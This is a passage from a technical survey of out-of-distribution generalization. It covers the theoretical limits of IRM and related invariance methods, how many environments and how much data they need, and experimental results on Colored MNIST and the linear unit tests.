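VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, has a similar weakness. Choosing $p$ so that $p\cdot\mu_e$ is proportional to $\sigma_e$ instead of $\sigma_e^2$ gives a spurious classifier with the same zero-one loss in every training environment. In the two-environment example, this classifier's error is 0.282 in both environments, so it incurs no penalty and has a lower training error than the invariant feature.

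### Non-linear representations

Theorem 6.1 covers the penalized form of IRM and allows nonlinear representations. It describes a predictor that ignores spurious features near the training data and uses them elsewhere.

In the simplified version, all spurious variances are 1. Each training mean $\mu_e$ and each mirror image $-\mu_e$ is the center of a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon > 1$. When $z_{spu}$ lies inside one of these balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Otherwise, it outputs all the features, and the classifier applies the weights that ERM would give them.

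Almost all training inputs fall inside the balls, because in high dimensions a normal variable is usually about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from its mean. The fraction outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

The value of $p_\epsilon$ is less than four in a million when $d_s = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$. IRM's penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, apart from a factor that depends on $\epsilon$, $d_s$ and the lengths of the means. The predictor is therefore almost indistinguishable from the invariant one on the training data.

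Now suppose that the spurious mean of a test environment is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ from every training mean and every mirror image, for some $\delta > 0$. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction $q_{test}$ of test inputs, where

$$q_{test} = \frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}.$$

With five training environments, $\delta = 3$ and the values above, $q_{test}$ is about 0.0002. The balls have a radius of 14, and the test mean must be at least 44 from each ball's centre.

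The error in the test environment exceeds $0.975 - q_{test}$ under two more conditions. One is that ERM's spurious weights are reasonably good in every training environment. Formally, the average score they give to positive inputs is at least $1-\gamma$ times the average from the best spurious weights for that environment, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The other condition is that the test mean reverses a combination of training means, $-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, and is large enough:

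$$\sum_e \alpha_e\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert^2/\sigma_{inv}^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{ERM}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of a positive label, and $\sigma_{ERM}$ is the standard deviation of ERM's score within a class.

Reversing the sign of one training mean does not produce this failure, because the balls around the mirror images cover that case. The test environment must also be far from anything seen in training. The theorem proves that a bad predictor with almost no penalty exists, but not that training would find it, since a neural network might not learn a representation that changes abruptly at the surface of a ball. Still, a low penalty alone does not guarantee good performance in distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ERM could be expected to do as well as IRM.

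### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM's constraint compares only the best classifiers in different environments. Other methods directly use the changes in each class's mean and covariance between environments.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives two such methods for the Gaussian model. One of them, ISR-Mean, averages the positive inputs in each environment. The invariant part of this average is the same in every environment, so any difference between two environments' averages points in a spurious direction. With $d_s+1$ environments in general position, these differences span all the spurious directions, which the method discards before training a classifier. Because ISR-Mean does not depend on the variances, it also works in the example above with spurious means 3 and 5, where IRM selects the wrong feature.

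ISR-Cov uses the covariance of the positive inputs instead. In the model, the covariance matrices of two environments differ only in the spurious features. If $\sigma_e^2$ differs between the environments, this difference reveals all the spurious features at once, so two environments are enough. In the two-environment example, the feature means differ by $(0,1,-1)$, which reveals one spurious direction, but the variances change from $(1,1,1)$ to $(1,2,2)$, which reveals both spurious features. ISR-Cov assumes that every spurious direction has the same variance within an environment. If one spurious feature kept the same variance in both environments while the other's changed, the method would wrongly classify the stable one as invariant.

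With more than two classes, the class means provide more information per environment. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) reduce the requirement to $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ environments for $k$ classes, or 11 for 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes. They assume that the spurious means of all classes and environments together span as many dimensions as possible. This assumption is not quite enough, because the proof needs the shifts between environments, taken over all classes, to span the spurious directions. The two-environment example satisfies the assumption with $k = 2$, but its positive and negative classes shift along the same line, so one spurious direction remains hidden.

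Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the spurious covariance matrix in each environment to be any bounded matrix plus a random one. They prove that ERM and IRM can still fail with $d_s$ or fewer environments. Their algorithm takes a small group of environments and finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the label, is the same throughout the group. It discards the rest and repeats with a new group. A spurious combination that matches in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with $d_s$.

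These reductions depend on the invariant features having the same distribution within each class in every environment. The original form of IRM assumes only that the expected label given those features stays the same. Suppose one hospital sees more advanced pneumonia than another, so its positive X-rays show larger shadows. The probability of pneumonia for a shadow of a given size could be the same in both hospitals, but a method that matches distributions might discard shadow size. Arjovsky and colleagues had made a similar objection to matching feature distributions.

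In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) instead propose testing whether a classifier is calibrated in every training environment. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a probability of 70%, 70% are positive, and likewise for every other probability. They prove that a linear classifier calibrated in more than $2d_s$ environments in general position has no spurious weight. This is about twice IRM's threshold, but the proof allows any covariance matrices. Two environments would not be enough in the example, because a classifier based on $u$ is calibrated in both. When $u = 1$, it gives a probability of 71%, which is correct in both training environments, but the true probability in the test environment is 29%. The test must also require accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts the average frequency of the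 label is calibrated wherever that frequency is the same.

The table compares the requirements for linear models.

| Method | Environments needed | With 100 spurious dimensions | Main assumption about the environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_s + 1, or d_s + 2 with unequal variances | 101 or 102 | Spurious means in general position |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | 101 | Class means of invariant features stay fixed |
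| ISR with k classes | d_s/k + 1, rounded up | 11 for ten classes | Class means shift in enough directions |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Invariant covariance stays fixed, and variance changes in every spurious direction |
| Iterative feature matching | Order of log d_s | Depends on unstated constants | Spurious covariances vary randomly |
| Calibration | More than 2d_s | 201 | Spurious means and covariances in general position |

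### Learning without environment labels

All these methods need to know which environment each training example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that without this information, or a substitute for it, the data cannot determine which features are invariant.

Their example amounts to pooling the two training environments of the earlier two-bit problem. In the pooled data, the shape and the colour both match the label with probability 0.6375, only the shape matches with probability 0.1125, only the colour with 0.2125, and neither with 0.0375. These figures arise if the shape always disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while the colour disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. They also arise if the colour always disagrees 15% of the time, while the shape disagrees 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. The shape is invariant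 in the first case and the colour in the second. An algorithm given only the pooled data must treat both cases alike, so it fails in at least one. Environment labels would show which bit's reliability varies.

Some methods try to infer the environments from the errors of a trained classifier, which in effect assumes that the classifier learns certain features first. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, one of these methods learned shape whether the invariant feature was shape or colour.

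Lin and colleagues instead propose forming environments from additional information, such as the time or place of a photograph. This information must meet two conditions. No division of the data based on it may change the relation between the invariant features and the label, and for each spurious feature, some division must change that feature's relation to the label. Given further assumptions, they prove that their method selects exactly the invariant features when both conditions hold, and that it can fail when either is violated. For X-rays, the date of the scan might meet the conditions, but the treatment a patient later received would not, because it depends on the diagnosis and so carries information about the label that the X-ray lacks.

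### Which of IRM's original claims survive

The central claim of Arjovsky and colleagues still holds for linear representations. With enough varied training environments, a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint is invariant in all allowed environments. Their claim that learning invariances allows extrapolation holds under the same conditions. For linear representations and linear classifiers, a zero penalty in the practical version, IRMv1, is equivalent to IRM's constraint, so both claims also hold for IRMv1 if its penalty is exactly zero and the environments are varied enough. In the second two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, a predictor that uses the colour has zero penalty however reliable the colour is, so no number of environments would rule it out.

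The suggestion that two environments are often enough holds in some problems, including the regression example and the first two-bit example, each of which has a single spurious feature. It fails in the Gaussian model once there are two spurious dimensions. The background of a photograph probably has many more than two, so a method's success on a task where only the colour is spurious is weak evidence that it can tell cows from camels in photographs.

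Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would remove a degree of freedom for non-linear representations, as it does in the linear case. Theorem 6.1 shows that a small penalty does not ensure this, no matter how many training environments there are, if some test environments are far from all of them. A guarantee for the non-linear case would have to restrict the representations or the allowed environments.

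The argument against shuffling data from different environments together is now stronger, because Lin and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions or side information, no algorithm can recover the information that shuffling destroys.

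## Proofs about limited data, interpolation and computing time

The environment counts in the previous section assume unlimited data and computing time. In practice, many models have more adjustable weights than training examples. Many different classifiers can then usually fit every example, and how close the learner comes to the error floor depends on which one its training method returns. Even with ample data, finding the invariant features may take an infeasible amount of computation.

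### Separating the data with a margin

A classifier interpolates its training data if it fits them perfectly. Wald and colleagues study interpolation in their Gaussian model, described earlier, with two training environments. The spurious signal has strength $\theta_1 = 1$ in the first environment and $\theta_2$ in the second. The environments have $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples respectively, $N$ in total, and the number of dimensions $d$ is larger than $N$.

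They do not define interpolation as zero training error, because a flexible enough model can turn any classifier into one with zero training error by adding an exception for each training example it gets wrong. Instead, they require a normalized margin $\gamma > 0$:

$$\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\lVert w\rVert} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}\quad\text{for every training example } i.$$

Since $\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ is roughly the length of an input, $\gamma$ is a distance from the boundary relative to that length.

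Theorem 1 takes any sample sizes above 65, any margin $\gamma \le 1/(4\sqrt N)$, any target error $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. For some signal lengths $r_c$ (invariant) and $r_s$ (spurious), some $d > N$ and some $\sigma$, each of these statements then holds with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage rule returns a classifier with worst-case error below $\epsilon$.
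- The average of the vectors $y_i x_i$ separates the training data with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- Any classifier that an algorithm computes from the data, and that separates them with margin $\gamma$, has worst-case error at least one half.

The error floor is therefore below $\epsilon$, yet every algorithm that requires the margin does no better than random guessing in some environment. The third statement assumes that the directions of the two signals are random, since otherwise an algorithm could return the invariant direction without using the data. The theorem as worded also allows $\theta_2 = 1$, but the first statement fails there because the two environments are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal which signal is spurious.

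### Why the margin brings in the spurious signal

The proof first shows that it is enough to consider weight vectors that combine the training inputs, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. In so many dimensions, any other component of $w$ points in an essentially random direction relative to the two signals and barely affects predictions. The rest of the proof shows that the margin requires large coefficients $\beta_i$ on the first environment, whose examples carry the spurious signal.

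An example with numbers shows how. Let $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_2 = 0$, $\gamma = 1/120$, $r_c^2 = 0.0001$, $r_s^2 = 0.001$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/d$. For very large $d$, the noise in each input has length close to 1 and is almost orthogonal to the noise in every other input. Scale $w$ to length 1, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. For an example in the first environment, the label times the score is then about

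$$\beta_i + r_c^2\,(B_1+B_2) + r_s^2\,B_1.$$

The margin condition requires this to exceed $1/120$ for all 800 examples, and hence on average:

$$\frac{B_1}{800} + 0.0001\,(B_1+B_2) + 0.001\,B_1 > 0.0083.$$

Because $w$ has length 1, $B_2$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so $B_1$ must be at least 3.1. The spurious part of the score, $r_s^2B_1$, is then at least 2.4 times the invariant part, $r_c^2(B_1+B_2)$. At $\theta = -1$, the spurious part outweighs the invariant part, so the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

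The invariant direction would separate the same data, because it scores each training example about $r_c = 0.01$ on the correct side, above the required 0.0083. But the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other separators.

The problem in the theorem depends on the margin $\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ requires a weaker invariant signal, because the proof needs $r_s^2/r_c^2$ to be at least a constant times $1+\sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)$. The result therefore does not show that interpolation fails in every problem with more dimensions than examples. The theorem also requires $\theta_2$ to be above about $-0.04$ in the example. This restriction disappears if $N_2 \le N_1^2\gamma^2/288$, but even at the largest margin allowed, the first environment then needs about 4,600 times as many examples as the second.

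### The two-stage rule

The rule that comes close to the floor splits each environment's data in half. It first averages $y_ix_i$ over one half of each environment, which gives two weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then uses the other halves to choose a combination $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$. Among the combinations that give positive examples the same average score in both environments, it picks the one that fits the labels best. This step only has to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, so a modest amount of data is enough.

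Apart from sampling error, the constraint means $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, which cancels the spurious signal. For example, if $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, the rule subtracts half of $w_1$ from $w_2$, which leaves half of the invariant signal and none of the spurious signal.

With $\theta_2 = 0$, as in the example above, the rule uses $w_2$ alone. If $d$ is 100 million, examples that did not go into $w_2$ get scores of about 0.0007 on the correct side, with noise of about 0.0001. The classifier is therefore right on practically every training example and is also close to invariant. Its margin is far below 0.0083, which is the only reason the theorem's third statement does not apply to it. Zero training error is thus compatible with a worst-case error near the floor, but requiring a larger margin rules this out.

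### The cost of memorizing exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had already proved a failure of this kind for the maximum-margin classifier, the separator whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to it when the data are separable.

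The model used by Sagawa and colleagues has one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_{core}^2$. It also has a spurious feature with variance $\sigma_{spu}^2$, whose mean is $y$ for a majority of examples and $-y$ for a minority, and many pure noise features with total variance $\sigma_{noise}^2$. The noise features distinguish each training example from the others, so a classifier can use them to correct its score on one example without changing its score on any other. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing the example.

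Their Theorem 1 assumes the following:

- The majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and the minority has at least 100 examples.
- $\sigma_{core}^2 \ge 1$.
- $\sigma_{spu}^2 \le 1/(16\log 100n_{maj})$, where $n_{maj}$ is the number of majority examples.
- $\sigma_{noise}^2 \le n_{maj}/600^2$.

With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, where the groups are the four combinations of label and spurious attribute. Without noise features, and with $\sigma_{core}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{spu}^2 = 0$ and the same majority share, a classifier trained with equal total weight on each group has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the groups grow. Its error approaches the floor, 0.159, as in the earlier example of Garg and colleagues.

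The proof compares the squared length of the weights under different strategies. Suppose there are 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples, with $\sigma_{noise}^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{spu}^2 = 0$. Raising one example's score by $s$ through the noise features adds $s^2/0.5$ to the squared length. A weight of 1 on the spurious feature gives every majority example the required score of 1. Each minority example starts at $-1$, and raising its score by 2 adds 8 to the squared length, so the total is about 800. A classifier that relies on the invariant feature has to correct a large share of all 200,100 examples, because that feature is often weak or points the wrong way.

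| Training set | Squared length, spurious feature only | Squared length, invariant feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples | 800 | 185,000 |
| 100 majority and 100 minority examples | 400 | 185 |

A method that favours small weights therefore uses the spurious feature and memorizes the exceptions. Memorizing them does not help with new minority examples, which have different noise. Giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not help either, because the maximum-margin classifier depends only on where the examples lie. Discarding most of the majority does help, because using the invariant feature then requires much smaller weights, as the second row shows.

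### Geometric skew

In that model, the invariant feature is noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers also rely on spurious features in tasks where the invariant features suffice. They define an easy task by five conditions:

- The invariant features determine the label exactly.
- Those features have the same distribution in every environment.
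- The spurious feature is independent of them once the label is known.
- The spurious feature has only two values in training, $\mathcal{B}$ and $-\mathcal{B}$.
- The input lists the features separately instead of mixing them.

The error floor in such a task is zero. If the invariant feature is also always 1 or $-1$, and all four combinations of the two features occur in training, the maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, however strongly that feature correlates with the label.

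The result changes when some animals are harder to recognize than others. Let $x_{inv}$ be $3y$ for nine animals in ten and $0.5y$ for the tenth, and let the background $x_{sp}$ be $y$ or $-y$. Suppose that 200 training animals stand on the usual background and five on the unusual one. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is hard to recognize, and in that case the maximum-margin classifier is

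$$\mathrm{sign}(0.57\,x_{inv} + 0.71\,x_{sp}).$$

The classifier is right on all the training data, but it gives a hard-to-recognize cow on sand a score of $-0.43$. When every background is reversed, its error is 10%. If the training set had included a single hard-to-recognize animal on an unusual background, the spurious weight would have been zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Let $\rho$ be the length of the smallest invariant weights that separate the minority with a score of at least 1, divided by the length of those that do so for the whole training set. The ratio is usually below 1, because a small group contains fewer hard cases. For $\mathcal{B} = 1$, their Theorem 1 bounds the spurious weight in any easy task:

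$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \ \le\ w_{sp} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 1/6, so the bounds are 0.18 and 5, and the actual weight is 0.71. The bounds are most informative when $\rho$ is near 0 or 1. $\rho$ approaches 0 as the minority disappears, and the spurious weight is then at least about 1. If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole set, $\rho$ is 1 and the spurious weight is zero.

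### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can use a spurious feature even without geometric skew, because it approaches the maximum-margin classifier very slowly. Return to the task with four combinations and $\mathcal{B} = 1$, and let $p$ be the share of training examples in which the background matches the label. For the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$ and continuous training from zero weights, the weights at time $t$ have an exact formula:

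$$w_{inv}+w_{sp} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{inv}-w_{sp} = \ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

The spurious weight approaches $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for $p = 0.9$. The invariant weight grows without limit, but only as fast as $\ln t$, so the ratio of spurious to invariant weight falls slowly, from 0.26 at $t = 100$ to 0.13 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so each step follows the average over all examples, which includes the spurious correlation. Later steps could undo this, but by then the losses and their gradients are tiny.

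Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues covers every easy task without geometric skew. The ratio of the spurious part of the score to the invariant part shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and more slowly for larger $p$.

However, this skew does not increase the zero-one loss in the example as long as the background stays within its training values. Both expressions in the formula are positive at every $t > 0$, so the classifier labels all four combinations correctly throughout training. At $t = 100$, it makes a mistake only if the background value has the wrong sign and is at least 3.8 times as large as in training.

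In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found experimentally that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a nonlinear rule in which the label depends on whether two input bits are equal, while a third bit matches the label with probability $1-\lambda$. A classifier that follows the third bit has an average error of only $\lambda$ but is wrong on every example in the minority group, where that bit does not match the label.

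In linear regression, a preference for small weights can itself introduce the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze ridge regression, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights to the squared loss. The label depends only on the invariant features. With many more examples than dimensions and $\lambda = 0$, the fitted model learns almost no spurious correlation. A positive $\lambda$ spreads the weight over correlated features. For one feature of each kind, both with variance 1 and with correlation $\alpha$, unlimited data and a true invariant weight of 1 give

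$$w_{spu} = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the spurious weight is 0.14. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the $\lambda$ that minimizes loss on new data from the training distribution lies in a range where increasing $\lambda$ strengthens the learned spurious correlation. Someone who tunes $\lambda$ on such data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious features.

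### When the search takes too long

Even when unlimited data identify the invariant features, an algorithm still has to find them. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, consider linear regression in two environments whose covariances are known exactly. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both environments, even when the invariant set is identifiable. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every pair of environments. Checking every set is feasible only for small problems, since 30 variables already give more than a billion sets.

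Gu and colleagues prove that guaranteeing even a reasonable prediction error is NP-hard for invariant prediction. Finding a sparse predictor in a single environment is also hard in general, but an efficient method that penalizes the absolute size of the weights still predicts well in that setting. Gu and colleagues' own method penalizes a variable more heavily if including it makes the best predictor vary more between environments, and it limits how many sets of variables it examines. It finds the invariant predictor efficiently only under extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

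NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and the proof builds these from logic puzzles. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask whether randomly generated problems can be hard too. They consider examples $(Z, Y)$ in which $Y$ depends on $Z$ only through one direction $v$ with few nonzero entries. Their answer assumes that exhaustive search can find $v$ from a polynomial number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it even roughly. They motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, the problem of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but state that they do not derive it from that problem.

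They then add one spurious feature,

$$W = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \eta,$$

where $\mu^{(e)}$ varies by environment and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. Two environments are enough for their Theorem 3.8. Exhaustive search recovers the invariant direction from polynomially many examples, and any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to it would contradict the assumption.

The only hard part of this problem is finding $v$, which would be just as hard with a single environment and no spurious feature. The covariance of $W$ with the label is $\mu^{(e)}$ times the variance of $Y$, so comparing two environments immediately identifies $W$ as spurious. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be as hard as an ordinary sparse search, but it does not show that removing spurious features adds to the difficulty. The assumption also excludes simple Gaussian models in which the covariance between $Z$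 and $Y$ points along $v$, because an algorithm could then estimate $v$ directly. Zhou and colleagues list other structures that make efficient recovery possible, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments.

### How much data, and how varied

The same paper gives rates for unlimited computing time in a linear-Gaussian model. The aim is to recover the $k$-dimensional space of invariant directions in $d$ dimensions from $n$ examples in each of $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments. Under regularity conditions that the theorem assumes, the best achievable expected squared distance between the estimated and true spaces, in the worst case over the model, is of order

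$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

The numerator is the number of parameters that specify the space, and the denominator is the total number of examples. This is the usual rate for a problem with that many parameters, so once the environments differ enough, requiring invariance worsens the rate by at most a constant factor.

To show what happens when the environments are similar, Zhou and colleagues assume that each spurious feature equals the label times an environment-specific coefficient, plus noise. The parameter $\gamma$, unrelated to the margin above, measures the largest difference between environments in a spurious feature's expected value once the invariant features are known. The number of examples needed per environment is then of order

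$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

When $n$ is well below $n^*$, the worst-case error of every estimator does not shrink. When $n$ is well above $n^*$, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$. Environments that differ a tenth as much therefore require a hundred times as many examples. If the coefficients are identical in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

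The paper concludes that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. But the proof of the $1/\gamma^2$ rate requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which again takes more environments than spurious dimensions. If the environments differ only in the colour of the grass, $\gamma$ can be large, but the lighting still looks invariant because it never changes.

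### What sparsity buys

A learner with a single training environment can still have a guarantee if the correct rule uses few features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider rules that depend on at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $f$ be the true rule, with no label noise, and let $D_k$ be the VC dimension of the permitted rules on $k$ given features, meaning the size of the largest set of inputs that these rules can label in every possible way. Their Theorem 3 requires

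$$m \ \ge\ C\,\frac{D_k + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-feature rule $h$ that fits all of them has error at most $\epsilon$ in training and in every environment where the features used by $h$ or $f$ have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily.

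A classical theorem bounds how often $h$ and $f$ disagree in training. The same bound holds in the other environment because whether they agree depends only on the features they use, and the distribution of those features stays the same. Sparsity limits the number of these features to $2k$. It also keeps the number of training examples needed low. For linear rules on 5 of a million features, the bound on the VC dimension is 715, compared with 1,000,001 for linear rules on all of them.

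The condition has to include the features that $h$ uses. Suppose the true rule is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule "$x_1$ if $x_2 = 0$, otherwise the opposite of $x_1$" also fits the data, but it is always wrong in an environment where $x_2$ is 1. Limiting rules to one feature excludes this rule.

In the earlier two-dimensional cow-and-camel example, the same restriction excludes every classifier that puts a small weight on the background. If the background matches the shape in 90% of the pictures, a few dozen examples will almost certainly include a mismatch, and then shape is the only single feature that fits. But if the background always matches the shape in training, both features fit, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer the shape.

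Theorem 4 relaxes the requirement of equal distributions. For the features that $h$ and $f$ use, every event with probability at least $\epsilon$ in testing must have at least $r$ times that probability in training. This condition is a quantitative version of support overlap. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of about $1/r$. If the background mismatches the shape in 10% of training pictures and 90% of test pictures, $r$ is 1/9, so about nine times as many examples are enough.

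The guarantee weakens when the input mixes the features, as pixels do. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space instead of a few coordinates. But every linear classifier depends on only one direction, that of its weight vector, so limiting the number of directions excludes no linear classifier, even one that uses spurious features. For linear classifiers, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$.

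Label noise weakens it further. With noise, the paper's bound on the test error is

$$\frac{\text{opt}+\lambda}{r} + \epsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest training error of any permitted rule and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and test error. With fully informative invariant features and label noise $q$, opt is $q$ and $\lambda$ is $2q$, so even with $r = 1$ the bound is $3q + \epsilon$, three times the floor. With partially informative features, sparsity can favour the wrong feature. In the first two-bit example, the single bit with the lowest training error is the colour.

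## Experiments with spurious features planted by the researchers

The theorems describe classifiers that solve a training problem exactly. Real training finds approximate solutions, so researchers need experiments to see how close a method comes to the error floor. They often plant the spurious feature themselves, for example by colouring a handwritten digit or pasting a bird onto a new background, so that they know which feature is spurious and how its relation to the label changes. If they also add the label noise, they know the floor and can measure a method's distance from it. When the floor is hard to calculate, they can estimate it with an oracle, a classifier that cannot use the spurious feature because they have removed or scrambled it.

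### Colored MNIST

The two-bit example is based on Colored MNIST, a task in which the label indicates whether a handwritten digit is below five. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped labels and coloured digits with the same probabilities as in that example, so the error floor is again 25%, or an accuracy of 75%.

In the original 2019 experiments, a network trained with ERM had a test accuracy of 17.1%, not much better than the 10% from following the colour. IRM reached 66.9%, and the oracle, a network trained with ERM on greyscale images, reached 73.0%. IRM's error was therefore 8 percentage points above the floor, and the oracle's was 2 points above. IRM was also more accurate in training (70.8%) than in testing. Shape is equally reliable in both, so this difference suggests that IRM still relied slightly on colour.

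In this version, the shape is only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues also tested a version in which the label depends on the shape alone, which makes the shape fully informative. They compared ERM and IRM with IB-ERM and IB-IRM, the variants that add an information bottleneck:

| Test accuracy | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, shape partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
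| Label depends on shape alone | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |

The ranking agrees with their theorems. IRM's constraint helps when the shape is partially informative, and the bottleneck helps when it is fully informative.

The results are less encouraging when compared with the floor. With noisy labels, IB-ERM did no better than a classifier that gives every image the same label, so its 33-point lead over ERM is not evidence that it learned the shape. When the label depends on shape alone, the floor is close to zero, because networks recognize ordinary MNIST digits almost perfectly, but the best methods still misclassified 28% of the images. Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on tasks with fully informative features, but they list no oracle accuracy beside these results.

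### The linear unit tests

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) designed six small problems that avoid the complications of neural networks. By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and three environments, with 10,000 training examples per environment. For testing, they shuffle the spurious features among the examples, which breaks the link with the label. The oracle trains on shuffled data too. Shuffling is milder than the worst case because, on balanced classes, it gives a classifier that uses only spurious features an error of about one half, while reversing the correlation could push the error close to one.

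Example 1 is a regression problem in which the invariant features cause the label and the label causes the spurious features. Example 2 imitates the task of telling cows from camels. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the three environments, and the numbers that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the background. In Example 3, all features are Gaussian. The invariant features of the two classes lie close together, while the spurious features separate the classes widely, but in a different random direction in each environment. The other three problems are versions of these examples with rotated inputs, so every input mixes invariant and spurious features.

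Ahuja and colleagues ran the tests with three and six environments. The table gives the squared loss for Example 1 and the error rate for the others:

| Problem | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
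| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Example 1 fits the theory for regression with partially informative features. IRM closed 75% of the gap between ERM and the oracle with three environments and 93% with six. Losses are larger with six environments because the added ones often have noisier labels.

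In Example 2, the theory for fully informative features correctly predicts that the bottleneck helps, but ERM and IRM failed for a different reason than the one stated in the theorem. Every combination of animal and background that shuffling creates also appears in training, so joint support overlap holds. Any classifier with the lowest possible training error would therefore reach the floor, which is zero, but ERM and IRM never found such a classifier. A classifier that uses only the background would have error rates of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 in the three shuffled environments, exactly the rates that Aubin and colleagues report for IRMv1. That classifier misclassifies only 3% of the training data. Correcting those remaining errors requires very large weights on the animal's features, which gradient descent takes a long time to reach.

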